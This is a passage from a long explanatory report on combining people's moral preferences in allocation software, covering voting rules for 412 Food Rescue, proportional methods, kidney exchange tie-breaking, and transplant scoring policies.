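With φ = 0.5, the models put neighbouring charities in the right order two thirds of the time. About 40 of the 60 models for P's supporters will therefore rank P above Q, and about 20 will rank Q above P. The other 40 voters have P and Q at opposite ends of their rankings, so almost all of their models rank the two correctly. Q wins the predicted vote by about 60 to 40, so every majority-consistent rule gets the order wrong. Adding more voters in the same proportions makes the wrong result more certain.

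In this case, the Borda count picks Q both before and after the errors. On the true rankings, Q has 840 points and P has 540. A majority contest counts slight and extreme preferences equally, but the models are much worse at predicting slight ones. In the Borda count, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes each one's score by only one point.

The theorem gives no figures for a panel of a particular size, so Kahng and colleagues also simulated 100 voters and 40 options. With φ at 0.3 or below, the predicted Borda count never reversed two options. At 0.4, the average error rate stayed below 1% even for the closest pairs. At 0.9, nearly tied options were reversed almost half the time, but errors fell quickly as the gap between options widened. This pattern held when they split the voters into two camps with opposite preferences. Every run used the same φ for how much voters differ and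 how much the models err, so the simulations don't cover a panel whose members agree closely but whose models are poor.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof multiplies the voters' probabilities, which is valid only if the models' errors are independent. In Pittsburgh, all the models used the same factors and the same kind of formula, so they all missed the same things, such as a preference for mid-sized organisations. If every model ranks a 500-client pantry 20 places too low, the pantry's average score is 20 points too low, however many people are on the panel.

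An organisation can check for shared errors by giving every model the same test questions, as the Pittsburgh researchers did. Suppose 14 models are each right 83% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least half the models would get the same question wrong only about once in 220 questions. Several such failures among 50 questions suggest a common cause. That cause may only be that the questions were close calls for everyone, so the researchers should check whether the models err in the same direction.

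The theorem also doesn't guarantee the right order when scores are close. For 23 models with equal votes and κ = 10, the bound in the proof guarantees the right order more than 99.9% of the time for charities whose average scores are 38 points apart. Below about 35 points, it guarantees nothing. The simulations suggest that a much smaller gap is enough. Even so, while the Borda count will reliably separate good matches from poor ones in a list of hundreds of charities, it may not order the top twelve correctly, which is one reason to show the dispatcher all twelve.

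Unequal votes also make averaging less effective at reducing errors. With the weights that participants chose, the 23 Pittsburgh models average out independent errors only about as well as 12 models with equal votes would.

Robustness compares a rule only with itself. A rule that always picked the nearest charity, regardless of the votes, would be perfectly robust. The theorem is a good reason to prefer the Borda count among rules that already seem fair, but it doesn't show whether Y or Z should have won the vote of five. Kahng and colleagues expect the result to extend to other rules that award fewer points for each lower place. They chose the Borda count partly because it is easy to explain. For any recommended charity, the Pittsburgh tool can show its average position in each group's predicted rankings and the factors on which it stands out, such as being the eighth closest.

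### The list of options can change the winner

In the vote of five, everybody prefers Y to X, so X cannot win. But if X closes for the day, the Borda count gives Z three points and Y two, so Z wins instead of Y. X affected the result because two people ranked it between Y and Z, which widened Y's lead over Z on their ballots.

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with an even split between two rankings of five options:

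- *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*
- *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*

Option *x* wins with 6 points to 5 for *y*. Without *u* and *v*, *y* wins by 3 to 2. Both rankings place *u* and *v* just below *x*, so *x* gains points on any option ranked below them. This could happen to a food charity by accident. If two new pantries opened beside an existing one and were slightly worse on every factor, the older pantry would gain points on competing pantries in other districts.

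Majority rules compare only two charities at a time, so they avoid the problem as long as majority preferences don't tie or form a cycle. Averaging always avoids it, because a charity's utility doesn't depend on which other charities are on the list.

With hundreds of charities, removing one changes the gap between two others by at most one point per vote, so a single closure will rarely affect the result, though removing a large block might. This is another reason to filter out charities that can't take the donation before counting the votes. The organisation should apply the same filter each time. Otherwise, staff could change the result by deciding which charities with no chance of being chosen to leave in.

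### Groups that lose every time

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object that averaging gives minorities less than their share. They consider a population of two groups, where everyone within a group agrees. They picture each group's weights as an arrow and give all the arrows the same length, so that nobody gains influence by having larger weights. The averaged arrow points between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's.

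The share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of one third, this formula gives:

| Random pairs of options that the groups dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 32% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 83% | 16% |

A minority that mostly agrees with everyone else gets almost its full share, while one with very different views gets only about half its share, although it has the most reason to want a say. This is consistent with the first example in this section, in which averaging gave one person out of three her way, because averaging can favour a minority in a single case while giving it too little over many cases.

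The results are worse if people misstate their views. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate just enough to cancel the minority's influence. If the minority is one third of the people, the majority has to shift its reported view by at most 30 degrees away from the minority's. Whenever the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, they never reach such a point.

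This threat seems remote for a food charity. To exploit the rule, people would have to know the combined weights and then fake dozens of comparisons consistently. Feffer and colleagues note that the Borda count can also be manipulated. In the vote of five, if two of the three people who favour Z dishonestly rank Y last, Z wins by 6 points to 5.

The concern about honest votes is even stronger for voting than for averaging. If only two charities are available and a third of the voters always disagree with the rest, that minority loses every dispute under the Borda count or majority rule. With more charities, the Borda count may find one that both sides can accept, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. Real groups are less united than those in the model, so the losses will usually be spread among more people.

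Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average. Taking the median of each weight makes it harder for one person to distort the result, but in their two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everybody is honest. The other option, picking one person at random and using only their weights, gives each group its exact share on average and gives nobody a reason to lie. Critics say it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. Drawing a new person for each donation would partly answer this criticism, because the effects of chance would average out over hundreds of deliveries.

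### Taking turns without a lottery

The rules that Chandak and colleagues study achieve something similar by tracking which voters have been getting the outcomes they want. In each round, every voter approves one or more options, and a group that always agrees is guaranteed a share of the decisions proportional to its size. If a group with 20% of the voters agrees in only half of the rounds, the stronger versions of this guarantee give it about 10% of the decisions.

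One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Every decision creates one unit of load, which the rule spreads as evenly as it can over the voters who approve the winner. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest load among its supporters as low as possible. Suppose three voters always want the nearest charity and two always want the neediest:

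| Donation | Supporters' load if the nearest wins | Supporters' load if the neediest wins | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Nearest |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Neediest |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Nearest |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nearest (tie) |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Neediest |

The three voters get three donations and the two voters get two. With only these two charities on the list, the Borda count would have given all five donations to the nearest one.

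Chandak and colleagues also adapt two other rules. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a budget to spend on decisions, and works only if the number of decisions is known in advance. Proportional Approval Voting counts each voter's first approved decision as 1, their second as ½, their third as ⅓ and so on, and maximises the total, so another success adds more for someone who has had few. This rule has the strongest guarantees, but it needs all the options and votes before it starts. A food charity can't use it because nobody knows next month's donations.

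Sequential Phragmén works one donation at a time, but in exchange its guarantee is weaker. It ensures that enough of the decisions will each be approved by at least one member of the group, but not that any single member will approve that many. In one example with ten voters and ten rounds, six voters agree on an option every round, yet none of them approves more than five of the ten decisions.

In simulations with voters in separate clusters, always taking the most popular option gave the highest average satisfaction, but in some set-ups it left the worst-off quarter of voters with almost none. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly. Chandak and colleagues found the same on ballots from American elections in 2020 and 2022, where Proportional Approval Voting made outcomes more equal with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

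In their Moral Machine test, separate country models gave fairer results than one pooled model, which supports the idea for virtual voters. But none of their experiments used the Borda count, so we don't know how much Pittsburgh would gain by switching.

Switching would also require someone to decide how many charities each model approves, since the models would no longer rank them all. If each model approves only its top charity out of hundreds, groups will rarely agree and the guarantees will mean little. A carload of bread would also count as much as a carload of meat. If the dispatcher overrules the recommendation, the program must record the load for the charity that received it.

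A deeper objection is that proportional shares may not suit moral judgments. The Pittsburgh participants were judging what would be best for everyone, and if 20% of a panel judges badly, it is odd to let them decide one case in five. The reply is that people can reasonably disagree about how much need should count, and no fact shows which of them is right. Chandak and colleagues mention a related proposal that a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct should give each theory influence in proportion to how likely they think it is.

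That reply works better for some decisions than for others. Alternating between nearby and needy charities is easy to defend because a pantry that misses out today can get food next week. A patient who would have received a kidney yesterday but doesn't get one today because it is another group's turn has a much stronger complaint.

### Matching the rule to the aim

| Aim | Suitable rule | What to watch for |
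|---|---|---|
| Let strong preferences count for more | Average the weights, as the heart transplant researchers did | The result depends on how the program scales each person's weights |
| Decide in a split second with a huge number of models | Average the weights in advance | Disagreement disappears before the decision |
| Find an option that most people can accept, using imperfect predictions | Borda count | Irrelevant options can change the winner, and errors that all models share don't cancel out |
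| Follow the majority wherever it has a clear preference | A majority-consistent rule | Wrong predictions about close pairs can reverse a clear majority |
| Give each group its share of many small decisions | Sequential Phragmén | Similar cases get different results |
| Settle a whole programme of decisions at once | Proportional Approval Voting | All the options and votes must be known at the start |

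For a service like 412 Food Rescue, the Borda count is a sensible default. The organisation should also rerun past donations under an averaged model and a majority rule, and look closely at any donation for which the three methods choose different charities. It should record how often the chosen charity is in each person's top ten. If that rate stays low for the same people month after month, they may be a minority poorly served by the Borda count.

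The organisation could then help them and still use a ranked list. Chandak and colleagues' rules come from methods for electing committees, and the twelve charities on the dispatcher's screen are much like a committee. If a proportional rule chose those twelve, a group with a quarter of the votes and a shared view would get about three of its preferred charities on the list. The dispatcher would still make the final choice, so the organisation would have to check how often the dispatcher picks those three.

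## Building stated preferences into kidney exchange

A food charity's program can simply rank the charities, because one delivery hardly affects whether the next is possible. In a kidney exchange, whether one patient can have a kidney depends on which others receive one, so the software can't just rank patients and serve the first. It is an optimiser, a program that searches for the set of transplants with the highest total value under fixed limits. Freedman and colleagues worked out how to put people's moral judgments into that search, but tested the result only in simulation.

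### How an exchange finds its swaps

Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, report that around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help. Such a patient and donor can join an exchange as a pair. At regular intervals the software works out which donors could give to which patients, then looks for two kinds of exchange:

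- In a cycle, each pair's donor gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first patient. Most programmes limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Surgeons try to carry out all the operations at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney.
- A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who has no patient of their own. This donor gives to the first patient, whose donor gives to the second, and so on. Chains can run longer because every patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, so nobody loses out if a later donor withdraws.

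Nobody can take part in two exchanges at once, so choosing one cycle rules out others. A fast method finds the best set when only two-way swaps are allowed, but no known method is fast on every pool once cycles of three are allowed. Exchanges therefore write the problem as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible cycle and chain.

The usual aim is the largest number of transplants. Patients generally live longer with a transplant than on dialysis, and counting transplants avoids judging one patient against another. But patients who are hard to match can miss out repeatedly under this rule. Choosing a different aim may also reduce the number of transplants by less than expected. Barkel and colleagues cite research for the Dutch programme by Glorie and colleagues (2022), who put years of healthy life first. The number of such years rose significantly, with at most one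 fewer transplant a year.

Several sets of swaps often give the same, largest number of transplants, so a programme needs a way to choose between them. A 2025 study by Demeulemeester and colleagues found that a standard solver returns some equally good solutions more often than others, so leaving the choice to the software is not neutral. Spain's programme breaks ties in stages. It first prefers solutions with more separate exchanges, which keeps each exchange short, then those with more back-up options in case a transplant can't go ahead, and only then considers weights on individual transplants. In the United States, a committee sets the weights, using factors such as which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues called this ad hoc and wanted to derive the weights from people's judgments instead.

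### Eight imaginary patients

The researchers began by asking 100 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four characteristics that the policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and removed any that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility. These were the four most popular:

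| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |

The researchers kept the first three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its lead. An open question also measures what comes to mind rather than what people would accept. Only nine people named criminal records, but Freedman and colleagues say perhaps 30 would have agreed if asked directly.

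Each category then became a factor with two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This gives eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 Mechanical Turk workers judged all 28 pairs, choosing who should get a single kidney in each. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice. They had read about waiting lists, not exchanges, so nothing prompted them to consider that each patient in an exchange brings a donor who will help somebody else.

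The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the resulting 8,092 answers. It gives each profile *i* a score *p*, and predicts that people choose *i* over *j* with probability

P(*i* over *j*) = *pᵢ* ÷ (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest to 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Share of comparisons won | Score |
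|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Light | Yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Light | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Light | Yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The first profile should beat the second in 1 ÷ 1.236, or 81%, of comparisons. The ratio between them, more than four to one, reflects how lopsided the choices were. People can agree almost unanimously about a small difference, so, as Freedman and colleagues point out, the ratio doesn't mean that saving the first patient is more than four times as important.

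They also fitted a version that calculates each score from the three factors. As published, these scores rank a heavy drinker above a cancer survivor of the same age, reversing the order in the table above. The scores appear to be printed beside the wrong row labels, because they don't multiply together as they should in this model. If they are listed in order of the researchers' profile numbers instead, they multiply correctly and the ranking matches the table. On that reading, being 70 cuts a patient's score to 9% of what it would otherwise be, heavy drinking cuts it to 13%, and skin cancer to 29%.

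### How the scores break a tie

The optimiser runs twice. The first run treats every patient equally and finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. The second run looks for the set of exchanges whose recipients have the highest total score, while requiring at least *Q* transplants.

Without this condition, the scores could reduce the number of transplants. One patient from the top row would outweigh four from the second row, whose scores add up to only 0.94. The respondents had only chosen between one patient and another, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use their answers to choose between one patient and four.

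Freedman and colleagues illustrate a tie with a pool of three pairs. Names and profiles make it easier to follow:

- Ruth has blood group A and her donor has group B. She is 30, drank little and has skin cancer in remission.
- Sam has group B and his donor has group A. He is 30, drank heavily and is otherwise healthy.
- Tom also has group B, with a group A donor. He is 70, drank little and is otherwise healthy.

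Ruth can swap donors with Sam or with Tom, but not with both. Sam and Tom can't help each other, because a patient with group B can't take a group A kidney. The first run therefore finds that *Q* is 2, and the second compares the two possible swaps:

| Swap | Transplants | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Sam | 2 | 0.236 + 0.103 = 0.339 |
| Ruth and Tom | 2 | 0.236 + 0.070 = 0.306 |

Sam gets the kidney and Tom goes back into the pool. If an altruistic donor with blood group B came forward, all three patients could have a transplant and the scores would make no difference.

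### Who gained and who lost

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times using the scores and 20 times breaking ties arbitrarily. Pairs joined and left the pool each day, and unmatched pairs could remain in it. The simulated patients resembled those in the American national exchange as closely as the data allowed. Half of all planned transplants failed to go ahead in the simulation, which is somewhat pessimistic compared with the UK, where Barkel and colleagues report that about 69% of those selected from 2019 to 2023 went ahead.

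Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs. Arbitrary tie-breaks gave every profile roughly that chance of a match. With the scores, the profile in the top row of the table was matched nearly twice as often as the one in the bottom row. The scores substantially raised the chances of the top three profiles and substantially lowered those of the bottom three.

Nearly all of this change fell on pairs in which the patient has blood group O, the donor has group AB, or both. A group O patient can take a kidney only from a group O donor. Those donors are blood-compatible with everyone, so many can give directly to their own patient and never need an exchange. Group AB donors are also hard to match, because only group AB patients can take their kidneys. Pairs like these therefore build up in the pool, and there are too few suitable swaps for all of them, so a patient who loses a tie may not get another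 chance.

Pairs with other blood groups had high match rates under both versions. If one of these patients loses a tie, another suitable swap will probably turn up soon, so the scores mostly affect how long the patient waits.

Calling the scores a "tie-break" understates their effect. For patients with blood group O, they work more like a priority list, and they reduce the chances of a match for some of the patients who were already least likely to get one. Freedman and colleagues do not judge whether this counts for or against using scores. An exchange would have to decide, and could choose to break ties in favor of patients who are hard to match.

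The scores would have a smaller effect in a programme like Spain's, because its other goals would settle many ties before the scores were used. The simulation compared the scores only with arbitrary tie-breaking.

Freedman and colleagues also tested whether the size of the gaps between scores matters. They kept the order of the profiles but spaced the weights evenly, from 1 for the top profile down to 0.993 for the bottom one. Patients with each profile got matches at almost the same rate as under the original weights.

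Using the even weights can still change individual decisions. Suppose one set of swaps saves a patient from the top row and one from the bottom row, while another saves two from the second row. The first set has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.473), but the second has the higher total under the even weights (1.998 to 1.993). Perhaps such cases are rare and most ties are between one patient and another, where the decision depends only on which patient ranks higher.

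### What would change if personal models voted

The researchers in this study pooled everyone's answers into one score per profile instead of combining votes from personal models. A Borda count would have put the profiles in the same order. Each respondent judged every pair once, so the number of times they chose a profile equals the number of Borda points they would have given it. The share of comparisons a profile won is therefore its average Borda score divided by seven. Based on the scores, about 60% of respondents would choose Sam over Tom, so Sam would also win a majority vote.

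Personal models would also let an exchange give each group its own share of the vote, as in Pittsburgh. The exchange could see that 40% of people side with Tom, and use a proportional rule so that that minority sometimes gets its way.

The models could also vote on whole sets of transplants, but this would require more information from each person. To compare two sets, a model must add up one person's utilities, so the sizes of the gaps between those utilities matter. Someone who answers all 28 questions consistently reveals only the order of their utilities. The exchange would have to ask people about groups of patients, such as whether they would save one patient from the top row and one from the bottom row, or two from the second row.

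In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) tried to preserve disagreement without fitting a model to each person. Her program used the same answers to estimate how the weights for age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Whenever a pair joined the pool, the program drew one set of weights at random from that distribution and used it to judge every patient the pair's donor could give to. The weights did not represent that donor's own wishes.

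She measured success by how high a recipient's profile ranked, from first to eighth, under the drawn weights. The median rank was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no scores. About 62% of patients got a match under each method. But the new program's lead was close to guaranteed, because it was built to do well on the same rankings that the measure uses.

Looking at who received kidneys is more informative. The random draws still favoured the popular profiles, but less strongly than the single set of scores did, because an unpopular profile occasionally ranked highest. This is in effect the lottery from the previous section, in which one person's judgment decides each case. Tom would sometimes get the kidney instead of Sam, though he might find it hard to accept losing when the draw went against him.

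### Whether drinking should count

Doctors might object to letting 289 untrained people penalise patients for drinking, and a country's law might forbid using age as a factor. Freedman and colleagues reply that their study is a proof of concept and that nobody should apply its scores directly. In a real exchange, they say, experts should help choose the factors and advise the stakeholders who make the comparisons, for instance on the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. They add that medical training doesn't obviously help anyone decide how much a patient's children should matter.

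The question about drinking covered only the period before diagnosis because, according to the paper, drinking after diagnosis disqualifies a patient from the waiting list.

This is a fair defence of the study, but it leaves open what to do when doctors and the public disagree. The answer depends partly on which of the two reasons given in the kidney interviews leads people to count drinking. If they worry about how well the patient will look after the kidney, a doctor's estimate of how long the kidney will last would be a better factor than drinking. If they blame the patient, whoever is responsible for the policy must decide whether it should take blame into account.

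An exchange should decide which factors to exclude before it asks people to compare patients. If it bans drinking as a factor afterwards, an otherwise healthy 30-year-old still has two scores, 1.000 and 0.103, depending on how much they drink, and someone has to devise a way to merge them. Leaving a factor out doesn't guarantee fairness. Most people in the first survey did not find race acceptable as a factor, and it never appeared in the comparisons, but Freedman and colleagues accept that subtler forms of bias could remain.

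### Later work and actual use

John Dickerson, one of the researchers on the original study, and three co-authors reused its data in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026). They gave the same 28 comparisons to language models from 2024 and 2025, with 30 runs per model, and compared the results with the 289 people's answers. All the models agreed with people on the top two profiles and the bottom two, but many put light drinking ahead of youth. Some decided by a single factor. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes preferred a healthy 70-year-old who drank little to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

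The researchers also trained four models on a different set of kidney choices, using 30 answers from each of 132 people. The best model's accuracy on further answers from the same people rose from 58% to 77%, but a simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 78%. This gives an exchange little reason to replace a short table of scores with a language model. The study included no optimiser, and the researchers say they did not set out to evaluate clinical allocation policies.

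No exchange appears to have adopted such scores. Freedman wrote in 2020 that a committee still set the American weights. The European programmes that Barkel and colleagues describe rank goals such as the number of transplants and the length of exchanges.

The closest case in use is the allocation of lungs from deceased donors. Zilberstein and colleagues report that the American system now ranks lung patients by a weighted sum, and that a public exercise helped set the weights. Anyone could compare two factors at a time, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more. Zilberstein and colleagues object that asking about factors or single patients confuses the means of allocation with its ends. For kidney exchange, they point to 2026 work by Vayanos and colleagues in which people compare whole policies instead.

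## Asking about overall results: the heart transplant study

People who choose between two patients are in effect designing an allocation rule, one decision at a time. Zilberstein and colleagues think stakeholders should instead say what a transplant system ought to achieve over a year and let an optimiser decide which patient gets each heart. The idea comes from a 2015 paper on kidney exchange by Dickerson and Sandholm, who separated ends from means in designing an optimiser. The heart transplant study applies the same separation to the questions people answer.

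### Two patients or two years

The study's website showed participants two sets of yearly results side by side. One of the questions looked like this:

| Result | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
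| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

The screen also showed the differences as totals. Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year and 2,447 more life-years, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

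A question about two patients can't show such totals. Suppose a heart from a group O donor becomes available. Ann, who has blood group A, would gain 11 years of life from it, and Owen, who has group O, would gain 10. Many people would give it to Ann. But Ann could also take a group A heart, while Owen can take only a group O heart. If patients like Ann get the heart in every such case, group O patients will wait longer, although nobody chose that result. The study's simulation showed a mild version of this problem. Under a rule that always picked the patient with the most life-years to gain, 56.2% of hard-to-match patients received transplants, compared with 58.5% under the current policy.

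### How lungs got a scoring rule

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States. In 2018 its board decided to move every organ to "continuous distribution", in which patients earn points on several factors and the patient with the highest total comes first. Lungs switched in March 2023, according to OPTN (2024), so this scoring rule now determines the order in which patients are offered lungs.

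Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) gives 25% of the points to a patient's expected survival over a year on the waiting list and another 25% to expected survival over five years after a transplant. The rest goes to factors such as the patient's biology, whether the patient is a child, and how easily the lungs can reach the patient. A rating scale determines what share of each factor's points a patient receives. For example, every child gets the same number of points for being a child, while the points for distance follow a curve.

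OPTN used several methods to set the weights. One was the public exercise in comparing pairs of factors, which used a technique from the 1970s called the analytic hierarchy process. In its standard form, people say how many times more important one factor is than another. Someone might judge urgency to be twice as important as blood type and four times as important as distance, and blood type to be twice as important as distance. The weights must then be in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. If the judgments are inconsistent, the technique gives the weights that come closest to matching them.

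Members of the transplant community did this exercise in August 2020, and the lung committee prepared to repeat it that October (OPTN, 2020). According to the minutes, the results "can help inform" the weights. OPTN also ran what Valapour and colleagues call revealed preference analyses, which estimate weights from the rankings that existing policy produces. These analyses gave a patient's biology 15% of the score. The committee then wanted further analysis, so the final weights did not come directly from a public vote.

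Asking which factor matters more leaves out the size of the differences involved. A person might care more about blood type than about a 50-mile difference in distance, but care more about a 900-mile difference than about blood type. The committee had a partial remedy, an interactive tool described in OPTN (2021) that let users change the weights and see how the order of patients changed. It didn't show them how many people would die on the waiting list in a year.

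In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the lung score to a rise in organs going to patients out of order. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the board responded with emergency changes that applied before public comment. The board raised the weight on placement efficiency, which favours patients close to the donor, from 10% to 15%. The Lung Transplant Foundation, an advocacy group, says the change took effect in May 2026 despite unanimous opposition from the lung committee.

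The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected. It agrees that out-of-order allocation of organs deserves attention, but argues that nobody has shown that the extra weight would help (ISHLT, 2026). The board acted before analysts had finished the modelling that the lung committee had requested, and the society fears that the change will harm some patients, including those with blood group O. Both sides accept the goal but disagree about whether this weight would achieve it. Zilberstein and colleagues would have an optimiser answer that question. However, the critics could make such specific objections because the score is public and they could see which points had changed.

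### Where the heart proposal stands

Donor hearts are still allocated under an older policy, which sorts adult patients into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, and orders the patients in each tier by waiting time. A committee has been designing a scoring rule to replace this policy, and held an exercise on people's priorities in early 2024 (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, 2024). At the start of July 2025, the committee was drafting questions for a simulation of the rule (OPTN, 2025).

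HRSA then halted all new work on continuous distribution. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) says that OPTN must first deal with organs being allocated out of order, and that work can resume once those efforts have "meaningfully advanced". OPTN (2025) reports that the heart committee heard in September that the pause should last months, up to roughly a year. That year has passed with no clear sign that work has restarted. Zilberstein and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe the rule for hearts as under consideration.

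The goal for hearts isn't settled either. A study by Lyden and colleagues, published on the same date as the heart transplant paper, proposes ranking patients by a new urgency score. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that the researchers tested the score on records of 45,530 donor hearts. Among the patients it ranked first, 15.7% died within six weeks if they got no transplant, compared with 11.2% under the current system. The new score is better at finding patients who are close to death. But a very sick patient may live only a short time after the operation, so a system designed mainly to gain life-years would often choose somebody else, and better predictions can't settle which goal to pursue.

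### The questions and the people who answered them

The six results in the example question are objectives that Zilberstein and colleagues chose with help from clinical experts. "Disadvantaged communities" means areas that score at least 80 on an index of economic distress. "Hard to match" means having blood group O, or antibodies that would react to more than half of donors.

The program scales each result from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and shows only sets of results whose squares add up to 1. An option can therefore do better on one objective only by doing worse on another. This also makes a person's weights easier to find, because their favourite option always has the same proportions as their weights. For example, if the weights for two objectives are 0.8 and 0.6, the option (0.8, 0.6) has a utility of (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.6) = 1, while (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.96 and (1, 0) gets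 0.8.

The search has two phases:

1. For up to 30 questions, the program narrows the range of possible weights by cutting it near the middle.
2. If the range is still too wide, the program considers millions of possible options and removes any that can't be the favourite. It draws a small random sample from the rest, and the person ranks the sample through further comparisons. The ranking rules out many options the person has never seen. The program repeats this until only a few are left, then finds the best of those.

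The 26 people who finished needed about 40 questions on average, ranging from 17, all in the first phase, to 74. Another 22 people quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers removed their answers. The weights therefore don't reflect the answers of nearly half of those who started, some of whom may have found the choices too hard or objected to them.

Fourteen of the 26 volunteers from academic communities have doctorates, 15 live in the American Northeast and 16 are 35 or younger. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centres in the country, but the respondents do not represent those centres. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), a position paper by the same five researchers, lists surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators as stakeholders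 in allocation decisions. It recommends elicitation methods that take people's incentives into account. A surgeon whose programme is judged on one-year survival, for example, might have reason to play down five-year survival. The volunteers had little reason to misstate their preferences in this way, so the study can't show how well the method would work with people who do.

The averaged weights were as follows. The last column shows how much individuals differed.

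| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With so few people, life-years could have ranked above waiting-list survival by chance. The weights for hard-to-match patients also varied widely, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. This suggests that a few people cared a lot about this objective and most cared little, which the average doesn't show.

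### How well the weights predicted new answers

Each participant then answered ten randomly chosen questions as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. Accuracy was 82.3% for people who had typed at least one reason for a choice, which implies about 69% for the other half of the panel. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that those who gave reasons were more engaged.

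They also report 91.2% accuracy with a tolerance of 0.1, which means a prediction counts as correct even if the formula favours the option the person rejected, as long as the gap in utility is no more than 0.1. This tolerance is reasonable for showing that most errors are close calls, but it is large compared with the difference of 0.011 between the two best practical policies in the simulation. One person's weights could easily be too imprecise for choosing between those policies. Averaging 26 people's weights should reduce the random part of this error.

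### What the simulation found

The researchers used the averaged weights to set an optimiser's objective. The optimiser calculated the best allocation for January to March 2019, using complete records of which patients and donor hearts arrived during that period. The researchers then trained a small neural network to imitate those choices without information about future arrivals. When a heart becomes available, the resulting policy scores each patient by adding their predicted gain in life-years to a correction from the network, which reflects the other objectives. It picks the patient with the highest score.

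The test ran on records from April to December 2019. No real patient received a heart because of this policy.

| Average result | Current policy | Most life-years first | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
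| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Distance in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the averaged weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best achievable utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the best possible utility, which an optimiser could achieve with full knowledge of the future, which no real policy has. Current policy achieves 0.66 of that utility and the optimised policy 0.95.

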